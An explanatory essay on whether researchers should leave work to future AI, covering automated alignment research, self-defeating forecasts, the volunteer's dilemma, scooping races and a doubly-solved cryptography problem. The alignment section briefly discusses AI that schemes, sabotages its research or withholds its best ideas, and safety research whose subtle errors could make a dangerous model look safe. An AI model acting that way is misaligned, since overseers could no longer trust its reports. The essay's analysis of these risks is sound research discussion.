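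If the date when more capable systems will arrive is certain, it can still count against a project. A five-year project can't meet a deadline two years away, so it adds nothing unless someone can use it half-finished, as Nesov proposes. It would fail because it was late, not because an AI could reproduce it.

The deadline rules out help only from the AI whose safety is in question. A weaker AI that is available in 2028 and safe enough to use could do the research before 2030. The debate over delegating alignment research is largely about whether such an AI will exist in time and whether anyone could trust its work.

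### The case for delegating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this research may have a deadline. In most fields, people find their mistakes by trial and error. If developers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may release it before anyone notices the error, and the harm could be catastrophic. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Developers also partly control the deadline, because they can postpone a release.

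In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that people build a "minimum viable product", an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. Leike also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million suggestions from a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) announced the same goal that August. A year later the company set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher and solve the problem within four years, according to a podcast interview with Leike, AXRP's *24* (2023).

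*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) observes that some version of using AI to do safety research is now the main plan at the leading companies. Anthropic says that automating alignment research is becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI, but comments that the only proposed solution isn't necessarily a good one.

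Leike, now at Anthropic, argued again in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Claude already wrote almost all of the team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. But Leike said that nobody had solved the hard part, aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand.

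### Reasons to do some of it in advance

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that using early AI systems for alignment is extremely important, and says this is a major reason his own work may not matter in the long term. But he gives several reasons for people to do alignment research in advance.

AI may become dangerous before it becomes good at alignment, or may stay worse than people at some parts of the research. People who are good at alignment are also more likely to recognize progress, which helps them train and supervise an AI to make it. Research also has a serial depth, which is the number of steps that researchers have to do one after another. As with Rivest's puzzle, adding workers doesn't shorten this chain, so starting on it early may let people make better use of a great deal of AI labor later. Alignment may also turn out to be impossible, and if people learn this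 early, they have more time to agree not to build the dangerous kinds of AI.

Only the last of these is a reason to want the answer itself as early as possible. The others are about making it work to delegate research to AI. Christiano thinks the best argument for doing alignment research now may be that it is a great way to learn how to automate it.

#### When AI speeds up everything at once

Leike acknowledged in 2022 that by the time AI could help much with alignment, it would probably already be automating other AI research. The two kinds of work require similar skills. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) likewise expects the abilities needed for alignment experiments to overlap very heavily with those needed to make AI more capable.

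If AI speeds up alignment research and capabilities research equally, it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when AI begins to help, alignment research needs six more years at the human pace and dangerous AI is five years away at that pace. If AI then makes both ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in 6 months, and the alignment work is still late because it takes 7.2 months.

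If people had done two more of those years of alignment research beforehand, the remaining four would take 4.8 months and the work would be ready in time. Those two years save only 2.4 months once research has sped up. That would be a small gain for so much work if the research were on a treatment, but here it is enough to meet the deadline. Developers could also meet it by pausing work on capabilities for six weeks while AI finished the alignment research, so the case for early work is weaker if one expects them to pause when necessary.

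### Which alignment work people can check

Whether people can delegate a task depends heavily on whether they can tell good work from bad. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
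| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

People have a good record of judging the first two kinds of research. Alignment experiments are in some ways easier to run than experiments in biology or physics, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and run it again at computer speed. Conceptual research includes philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith expects developers to need some conceptual research to build superintelligence safely.

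Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first and using them to find out how far to trust AI with the rest of the research. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and see whether it does honest work on harder ones that people can still check. If it does, that is some evidence that it would also do honest work on problems too hard for people to check. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them.

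This plan uses AI to find out whether to trust AI, which may sound circular. Carlsmith replies that developers wouldn't need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics, and he is cautiously optimistic that they can build a good alignment researcher without a major conceptual advance. But they do need to make sure the AI isn't scheming, which means secretly working toward goals of its own. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and people checking for honest mistakes could easily miss this. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets the same condition for letting AI do virtually all safety work. It adds that the safest time to hand over the work is when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires.

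Delegating alignment research to AI also requires examples of good work. These are scarce because the field is young and has few experts, and Carlsmith lists this shortage of data among the reasons even a capable and honest AI might fail. A good alignment paper written today could therefore be a useful example for AI to learn from, even if later AI makes its result obsolete.

#### Errors that look like good research

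Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried than Carlsmith about honest mistakes. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 170,000. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and each is wrong exactly when that assumption is false, the chance is 30%. A reviewer could check every calculation in every paper and still not notice the shared assumption.

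Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed that light traveled through an ether. Experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers of superintelligence could safely learn in the same way, and conclude that AI has to do this kind of work reliably the first time. They propose preparing now, for instance by testing whether AI can solve research problems that people have already solved but that were not in its training data.

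### What AI has done in alignment research so far

AI has become very good at the alignment work that is easiest to score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher. This imitates the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

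Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had already released, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one method on that model, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. But the result suggests that AI, like human researchers, can find methods that work only on the models used to develop them.

A larger experiment in August was more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The AI reduced all ten, and its methods also worked on a test it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one problem, covering seven of the ten.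 On average, the AI beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. It cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

The comparison gave the AI an advantage because it could test a method and improve it, while the people could not. Its score was also the best of about 150 attempts. A separate comparison provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues gave the AI a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let it choose its own in another 30, and the human ideas made no difference.

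Chen and colleagues also tried something close to what Leike's plan requires. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the ten behaviors, so a model could do well on all of them and still be unsafe in other ways.

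People still seem to matter more when deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents that create new tests for AI, and found that human researchers were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This fits the August result, in which people had chosen the problems and the tests before the AI began.

The redundancy argument is strong for some alignment research. A student who plans to spend two years reducing a model's flattery on standard tests can't justify the project by saying it must be done before superintelligence exists, because today's AI can already do much of that work. Cotton-Barratt argues that when experiments are easy to run, working out what they should measure becomes more important. David Demitri Africa, in a forecast from about April 2026, thought that by mid-2027 researchers could probably leave open-ended experimental work to AI, but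 not a whole cycle of research. If AI progressed faster than that, researchers would mostly be managing AI by then.

### Choosing an AI's goals

Developers who could make an AI pursue any goal would still have to choose one. Some researchers argue that people should start examining possible goals now, because someone may launch a powerful autonomous AI before anyone has found the flaw in its goal.

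One well-known proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have an AI do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, a delegate for each person negotiates in a kind of parliament to settle disagreements. The parliament's rules give extra influence to anyone who wants other people to suffer, and this influence grows with the amount of harm they want. The problem went unnoticed for many years, until Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the original proposal, added a description of it in 2023.

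The rules came from Bostrom's idea for helping one person weigh several ethical theories. They worked well enough there because few ethical theories demand that the others suffer. But among billions of people, some want others to suffer. A rule that is sensible in philosophy may therefore be dangerous in an AI, and people may not notice the danger unless they study the rule for that use.

Research on what goals to give an AI may be needed early, because the people who control AI later might not wait for it. The usual argument for postponing it is that developers could first build obedient AI with no grand goals of its own, use it to hold back rival projects, and then think about goals for as long as they like with its help. But a coalition of governments in control of the obedient AI could fall apart, or a leader could want to settle the matter before an election. The people in control might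 then launch an AI with the best goal anyone had proposed by that date.

AI assistants might not remove the problem either. An assistant told to work out "what we want" needs a rule for who counts as "we" and how to settle our disagreements, and whoever chose that rule has already made part of the decision. This matters more as people hand over more of the question.

These replies show that time could run out, but not that it will. There is a deadline only if someone launches an AI that people can't correct afterward, which may never happen. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* also doubts that anyone can solve problems like this within a decade. That objection is weaker here, because finding a fatal flaw in a proposal can be enough to stop people from using it, and is much easier than finding the right goal. But finding flaws may also be easier for AI, which weakens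 the case for doing this research now. Carlsmith found models decent at philosophy in 2025, and a model can criticize a written proposal without anyone giving it much power.

### How much can wait

Early alignment research may address the wrong kind of AI. Leike says that when he first made his proposal, it was much less clear how the technology would develop, and reinforcement learning has since become a far bigger part of training. Many current methods depend on people reading and understanding what a model writes, and Leike expects they won't work the same way once models do things people can't follow. A researcher could spend three years perfecting such a method and finish on time, only to find that nobody can use it.

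Most of the research may also be done after more capable systems exist. If 10,000 copies of an AI each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do in a month what would take one person more than 8,000 years. This is a good reason to wait on work that AI can do in parallel and people can easily check.

It is a weaker reason when the early work changes what those 10,000 copies do. If they spend the month improving a misleading test, they may produce 8,000 years of research that makes a dangerous model look safe. Someone who found the test's flaw beforehand would have contributed far more than a year's share of the work. Few projects will be that important, and researchers can't be sure in advance which will. But such mistakes do more harm when the later workforce is so large.

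Buck Shlegeris, now at Redwood Research, once listed what would persuade him that more work on AI safety had little value. One condition was that people no longer had a comparative advantage over AI at that work. This is stricter than requiring AI to be better at it, because if computing power is limited, people may still be useful at the tasks where AI's lead is smallest, even when AI is better at everything. His other conditions included a clear plan for aligning superintelligence that needed no further work, and a world that would do enough alignment research without him.

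Shlegeris expected the loss of comparative advantage to be "pretty obvious if it happened". It probably will be for research whose results can be scored, and the August experiment suggests that the loss is already close for some tasks. It may be much less obvious for conceptual work. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI could write convincing safety research with errors that nobody notices, and people might stop working on alignment while they are still needed.

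## What happens when everyone expects someone else to solve it later

An alignment researcher who stops work because they expect AI to take it over soon hardly changes the date when AI can do so. But if all alignment researchers stop for the same reason, that date may change a great deal, and the forecast they relied on can turn out to be wrong.

### Forecasts that fail if everyone believes them

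As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI will be able to predict a rare disease three years from now if all doctors keep collecting patient data, but six years from now if they all stop. If only some stop, the date falls proportionately in between. Suppose also that doctors stop collecting data if they expect the AI in less than four years, and otherwise continue.

If a forecaster says the AI will arrive in year 3 and the doctors believe it, they all stop and it arrives in year 6. If the forecaster says year 6, they all carry on and it arrives in year 3. Only a forecast of year 4 can come true, because the doctors then have no preference between stopping and carrying on, and it comes true only if exactly a third of them stop.

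The forecast of year 3 was accurate as long as doctors ignored it. A correct 1990 forecast of AlphaFold would likewise have depended on biologists ignoring it.

Other forecasts can come true even if everyone believes them. If a famous conjecture already has a precise statement, and AI companies have the computing power and the motive to try it, mathematicians stopping work on it would have little effect on when an AI settles it. Believing the forecast can even bring that date forward, since people who think an AI can solve a problem are more likely to ask it to.

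Asking what the AI still needs, and who would supply it if everyone believed the forecast, helps show which sort of forecast it is. A proof of the conjecture may need only a better model, which the companies will build anyway. The disease prediction needs patient data, and the people who would collect that data will stop if they believe the forecast.

No doctor can fix this alone, because one doctor's data barely affects the date. Each can therefore correctly conclude that stopping does no harm.

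### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed a game in which any one person can provide something for a whole group, but has to bear the burden alone. Everyone would rather someone else did it, and everyone loses if nobody does.

If the players in this game expect AI to do the work later, they can get a solution without doing anything, but they have to wait for it. Suppose several laboratories need the same dataset. If any of them builds it now, it is worth 10 to each laboratory. If none does, an AI will build it later, when it will be worth only 4 to each. Building it now takes resources worth 3 to a laboratory.

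A laboratory that builds the dataset gets 10 − 3 = 7, whatever the others do. One that waits gets 10 if another laboratory builds it and 4 if none does. So a laboratory should build the dataset only if nobody else will.

If the laboratories can agree on who will build the dataset, the problem disappears. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach such an arrangement without coordination. If the laboratories are all alike and can't talk to each other, the game has one other equilibrium, meaning a set of plans that no player could improve on by changing only their own. In it, each laboratory waits with the same probability q. Building and waiting must then be equally good, because otherwise they would all choose the better one. With n laboratories, this means that

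7 = 10 × (1 − q^(n−1)) + 4 × q^(n−1)

where q^(n−1) is the chance that all the others wait. Solving this gives q^(n−1) = 3/6, or

q = (3/6)^(1/(n−1))

Suppose a laboratory gives up 3 units of value if it builds the dataset and loses 6 if the dataset comes late. If each of n laboratories independently decides not to build it with probability q, the chance that nobody builds it is q^n.

| Laboratories | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody builds it | Chance that two or more build it |
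|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 15% |

With ten laboratories, the dataset comes late nearly half the time, and about one time in six at least two laboratories build it separately.

This happens because each laboratory considers only its own gain. If nobody else would build the dataset, a laboratory that builds it gains 6 − 3 = 3, while the ten laboratories together gain 60 − 3 = 57. Their expected total in this equilibrium is 70, compared with 97 if exactly one of them built it.

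The better the AI's later solution, the less likely anyone is to do the work early. If no AI were coming and a missing dataset were worth 0, the chance that none of the ten laboratories built it would be 26%. That chance rises to 46% if the AI's dataset is worth 4, and to 73% if it is worth 6. Yet each laboratory expects 7 in all three cases, because that is what it gets by building. The greater chance of having to wait cancels out the entire benefit of the better AI. Conversely, people are more likely to act if failure does more damage, as *Cooperation as a Volunteer's Dilemma and the Strategy of Conflict* points out.

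If the AI's dataset is worth 8, no laboratory should build its own, because building gives 7 and waiting gives at least 8. The redundancy argument is then right for each laboratory on its own. But if all ten wait, they get 80 in total, whereas they would get 97 if one of them built the dataset. They could all gain by each paying a small share of that laboratory's costs.

The percentages are not reliable predictions. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that evidence doesn't support the prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer, and *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome this sort of problem are easy to find. Real laboratories can talk to each other, and often one of them needs the data most or can collect it most cheaply. But the private gain is still 3 and the shared gain 57, however well people play the game.

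### Waiting to see what others do

Researchers may also wait because they want to learn from each other. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models players who gain nothing directly from one another's projects. But when one player invests, the others can infer that this player has seen something promising, so each has a reason to let someone else go first.

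Suppose two laboratories are each considering a large study of a new method. The study costs 7 and is worth 10 to a laboratory if the method works. Half of such methods work. Each laboratory has privately run a small pilot, which is right three times in four, and both pilots were encouraging.

Each laboratory estimates from its own pilot that the method has a 75% chance of working, so it expects to gain 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 by starting now. If it knew about both pilots, it would raise its estimate to 90% and expect to gain 2. It can't see the other pilot, but it can wait to see whether the other laboratory starts the large study.

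Suppose that waiting reduces any gain by 5%. If each laboratory were sure the other would start after an encouraging pilot, waiting would be worth about 1.2, compared with 0.5 for starting immediately. But then both would wait and neither would learn anything. In equilibrium, a laboratory with an encouraging pilot starts immediately with a probability of 42%, so when both pilots are encouraging, there is a 34% chance that neither laboratory starts. Each then lowers its estimate that the method works to just under 70% because the other delayed, and gives up on a method that probably works.

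Waiting doesn't help on average, since each laboratory expects to gain 0.5, exactly as it would if it couldn't observe the other. Lecture notes on the model, Ohio State University's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, show that, in general, delay uses up everything the players could gain by learning from each other. Chamley and Gale also found that beyond a certain point, extra players only add to the number who wait.

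The two laboratories could avoid all this by publishing their pilots. More generally, the risk of waiting depends partly on whether someone in the field has to produce the information. A researcher who waits for next spring's AI model will find out what it can do even if all their colleagues are waiting too, but may wait indefinitely for somebody to show that a new method works.

### Putting work off forever

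In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows the work may not get done early. The procrastination paradox, a puzzle from agent foundations, shows that work may never get done even though everyone is certain it will.

Imagine an endless line of agents, one for each day. Each can press a button, and each is satisfied if it or any later agent does. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent is just as sensible and will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put tasks off forever because they can always do them later.

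The mistake is that each agent's trust rests only on the next agent's trust, and the chain never reaches anyone who has to act. The problem gets worse if the reward for pressing the button grows by one unit each day it goes unpressed. An agent then always has a reason to wait one more day, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

Researchers don't have endless time, but they can get into the same position if they keep expecting better AI. Suppose an archive has thousands of handwritten letters to catalog. Each year the staff correctly expect that next year's AI will read old handwriting better, so if that is enough reason to wait, they will never start.

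One way out is to count the cost of waiting, which can give a best starting date, as it did for the starship.

A deadline also keeps people from putting the work off indefinitely, because eventually someone has no successor to leave it to. But if the catalog has to be ready at the end of 2030 and takes two years to make, work has to start by the end of 2028. Staff who think they can leave it until the last moment may finish two years late.

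If there is no deadline, the archive can commit to doing the work later, for example by giving one person the money and time to start in January 2028 with whatever model is best by then. The present staff would then have good reason to trust that the work will get done. A plan to "look at it again in 2028" wouldn't help, because by then another model will be due in 2029.

### Racing to finish first

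These games leave out the credit that researchers get for publishing, which can keep the private value of research high even when its social value falls. Gans, in *What will AI do to (p)research?*, argues that most research is "presearch", done in case somebody needs the answer one day. If AI can soon answer questions on demand, it may make more sense to wait until someone needs the answer.

Yet Gans, an economist, still writes papers because the incentives to write them haven't changed. He drafted one, about time travel and financial markets, in about an hour with OpenAI's o1-pro model, and the journal *Economics Letters* published it. Gans admits that nobody may want such papers later. Private incentives gave the laboratories too little reason to build a useful dataset, but they give Gans a reason to write papers that may be of little use.

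Competition can cause either delay or haste. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms considering the same risky project. Investing first brings a larger share of the market, but investing second lets a firm learn from its rival. Depending on which advantage matters more, the firms either race to invest first or each wait for the other. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) finds that two competing firms may both delay longer than a single firm would.

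Research on protein structures provides good evidence about haste. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In the paper's model, scientists can improve a structure by working on it longer, but this increases the risk that a rival publishes first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most.

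The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked beforehand. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of importance over two months sooner than those at the 10th, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so they also looked at publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as importance rose, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop.

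They also asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish an imaginary project. Those told a rival was unlikely said 17 months on average, while those told one was very likely said 11. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner if they had a rival.

A faster result isn't necessarily bad for society, since someone who needs only the rough shape of a protein gets it two months sooner. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Suppose one team could produce a sharp structure in a year but rushes out a blurry one in six months. Another team then has to spend a year making the sharp one, so the two teams spend eighteen months in total.

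Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. When somebody improved a structure, it took 3.1 years on average. The lost quality matters for medicine because about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurry to meet a proposed standard for designing drugs.

#### How much the runner-up loses

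Scientists seem to fear losing these races more than they should. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined 1,611 races in which teams had finished the same structure before either published. The losing paper got 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the two papers' total. Scientists in a survey expected it to get 59% fewer. They also estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first while their own finished paper was under review. In the data, the chance was about 3%.

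Even these milder rewards are out of proportion to the social value of winning. A team that publishes a week before another gets more than half of the citations, though the world gets the structure only a week sooner.

Expecting to lose to AI could make researchers rush in the same way. Someone who thinks an AI will reach their result next year has a strong private reason to publish this year, even if their proof is hard to follow or their experiment needs repeating. Hill and Stein studied human rivals, so we can't use their figures to estimate how large this effect is. Researchers may overestimate the danger from AI, as they overestimated the danger from each other, although most recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Rushing probably does the least harm where a computer can check the result, and the most where correcting a mistake requires a new experiment.

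### The same proof, three hours apart

In July 2026, two teams used the same AI model to prove the same result about unclonable encryption, a form of quantum cryptography that hides a message in a quantum state. Because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, the aim is to stop a thief from splitting the encrypted message between two people who can both read it once they learn the key. Researchers wanted a scheme that was efficient and highly secure without extra assumptions.

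UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted their proof at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a second proof three hours and eighteen minutes later. Neither team knew about the other. But Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* explains that Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at a talk in Berkeley that month, and that both teams had given it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

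Ananth and Sahai used the model through a system built at UCLA to help AI develop and criticize possible solutions. Ragavan gave the model new directions about every two hours and pushed it toward simpler techniques after its early attempts fell short. It found a complete proof in the sixth round. Although the approaches differed, Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls the two schemes and proofs "essentially identical", apart from one step.

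Two people can always both be right about a one-bit message half the time by agreeing on a guess. Both papers show that if the message is hidden in n quantum bits, no thief can raise this chance by more than about 2^(−n/2)/2, which is about 0.05 percentage points for 20 quantum bits.

As in Häggström's puzzle, neither team brought the result forward by much on its own. If Ananth and Sahai had done something else, the result would have appeared about three hours later. The second proof still had some value as a check on the first, and it gave researchers another way to prove the step where the two differed. The teams later merged their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), so they shared credit for the result.

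Even if neither team had done the work, the result might have come soon. Ananth and colleagues mention a third group that was independently studying a wider family of schemes that included this one.

The case also shows why it is hard to tell whether a forecast would still come true if people believed it. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. A forecast at that time that AI would solve it by mid-2026 would have been right, but other researchers kept working on it in the meantime. The successful scheme closely resembles one that Anne Broadbent and several collaborators published earlier in 2026, with a much larger set of possible keys. Nobody knows whether the model would have found it if those researchers had stopped.

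Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* quotes Ragavan as saying that this way of doing research has "nothing to do with" how Ragavan worked two months earlier. Easier attempts change the volunteer's dilemma. With ten laboratories, if the effort needed to produce the result falls from 3 to 0.3, the chance that nobody produces it drops from 46% to under 4%, and the chance that two or more do rises from 17% to 82%.

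This duplication wastes little. The ten laboratories spend 0.85 in total on average, compared with 2.2 when the work was expensive, and they almost always get the result early. So everyone waiting is still a danger for work that remains expensive, such as collecting patient data, but it is no longer the main danger for problems that AI can solve cheaply.

Researchers can reduce both waiting and duplication by telling each other what they are working on, but this is riskier when the work could earn them a lot of credit. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that if a team had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let that team work out the structure. According to Hill and Stein, the rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Tao warned after the Navier–Stokes announcement that even a rumor of progress on a famous problem can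 now prompt rivals to put AI to work on it. A laboratory takes much less risk when it announces that it is building a dataset that ten laboratories need but no other laboratory wants to build.

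## What people gain from doing research besides the result

A laboratory that needs a dataset benefits equally whether a person or an AI builds it, but people who do research usually gain more than the result. They understand the subject better, train students, and learn to judge other people's work. They also belong to a community that cares about the same problems, and many enjoy the work. The redundancy argument depends on the assumption that an AI's result will replace all of these benefits.

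Only some of these benefits depend on which problem a researcher chooses. Suppose a student spends a year proving a lemma that an AI will prove next year. The student learns to write proofs, and no AI can do that learning for them. But the student might have learned just as much from another lemma, even one with a known proof. The year wasn't wasted, but the training is no reason to choose this lemma over another.

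### The case that only the result matters

In 2014, Häggström looked for objections to Bostrom's view. The best one he could think of was that a mathematical discovery is valuable mainly for the process that leads to it, and that an ordinary human should do the thinking. He found this "arbitrary, artificial, and more than a little anthropochauvinistic" (biased in favor of humans). Anyone who makes the objection has to allow mathematicians many years of education and some caffeine but rule out much greater enhancements, and it is hard to say why the line should fall there.

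Häggström also doubted that the objection would persuade taxpayers. As an amateur chess player, he enjoys studying grandmasters' games and finds games between programs much less thrilling, although the programs play better. Audiences for music and novels might feel the same way. But almost nobody except professional mathematicians can enjoy Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Asking the public to fund mathematics for the sake of the process therefore comes close to asking it to pay for mathematicians' enjoyment.

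One commenter replied that mathematicians struggle to understand structures, that theorems are "just a spin-off", and that humanity's task is not to add to a list of proven truths. Häggström fully agreed that progress in mathematics includes more than theorems, such as organizing knowledge and passing it on to other sciences. But he asked whether it matters that unenhanced humans do all this, and nobody in the thread answered.

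For some research tasks, it probably doesn't matter whether a person or an AI does the work. If an AI explains a theorem to engineers as well as a mathematician would, the engineers lose nothing. But if people want to understand the theorem themselves, the AI has to teach it to them, not just understand it.

In March 2026, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues wrote in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI was changing mathematics so fast that mathematicians had to reconsider its "very intellectual basis". In July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", according to Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. Tao advised the audience to ask why they do mathematics.

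### Understanding

At a 2026 panel described by Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, moderator Heiner Linke asked whether humans have to understand something for it to count as understood, or whether a model's understanding is enough. A speaker quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* thought people might soon be able to outsource thinking, but not understanding.

People may not have to make a discovery themselves to understand it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker says the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, and that AI is already tremendously useful for this. If an AI proves a theorem next year and explains it, people may understand it as well as if one of them had proved it.

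David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) argues that proving theorems was often not the hard part of mathematics. Bessis's second-best result, by his own account, is a theorem in a paper on Garside theory, a branch of algebra. The proof took only a few pages once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding a language that made it easy to state. The paper never went to a journal, but a 700-page book adopted its language. Bessis also used one of the paper's definitions to solve a classical problem, which brought him far more prestige. He calls the David who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

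If an AI had solved the classical problem first, Bessis would have lost the prestige, but other mathematicians would still have had the definitions. This is a good reason to value more than the theorem, but it gives little reason to think that AI can't supply the rest. Baker expects AI soon to be as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive, and probably much more so. Roman Sauer, who found a favorite trick in OpenAI's solutions, warned in Proofs and Prompts that if mathematicians retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, their role will keep shrinking.

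Baker quotes an argument from Tao that does depend on the particular problem. Pure mathematicians usually pose a problem because attempts to solve it tend to develop the field, and they may not care much about the answer itself. If an AI solves the problem too early, especially without showing how, mathematicians may lose those developments, which Tao thinks can even leave mathematics worse off. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts, similarly calls open problems a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

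If Tao is right, two years of human work on a problem can be worthwhile even if AI solves it in the third, because people find ideas along the way that they can use elsewhere. But a researcher can't keep a problem open by working on it, so this is more a reason for AI companies to hold back than for any one mathematician to carry on. People can also get new ideas by studying an AI's proof. In November, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* carried the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs". Nobody knows yet whether simplifying these proofs teaches mathematicians as much as searching for their own.

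### Checking and using what AI produces

People who work in a field are also better able to use what AI produces there. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

Expertise seems to matter for this checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. This may be because only experts can spot the mistakes in such work, or because ChatGPT makes more mistakes there.

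AI can increasingly do the checking too. The Stanford Daily reports that mathematicians and an AI model called Gauss formally verified the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. But a verified proof may still be hard for anyone to understand. Wilton expected mathematicians to need months to check and digest the October solutions. After a quick look, he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

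If an AI explains why a drug fails in some patients, a doctor who has studied those patients for two years might notice that the explanation ignores their kidney disease, but so might a colleague who works on a similar drug. The need to check AI's answers is therefore a good reason to keep some active researchers in every field where people will rely on those answers, but it doesn't require a researcher on every problem. This reason is weaker where computers can do most of the checking.

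### Trained people

Henry Bradford wrote in Proofs and Prompts that becoming a mathematician takes so much time and effort that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to try. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu says graduate students need "time and space to struggle", and that AI is burning the ladders for the next generation.

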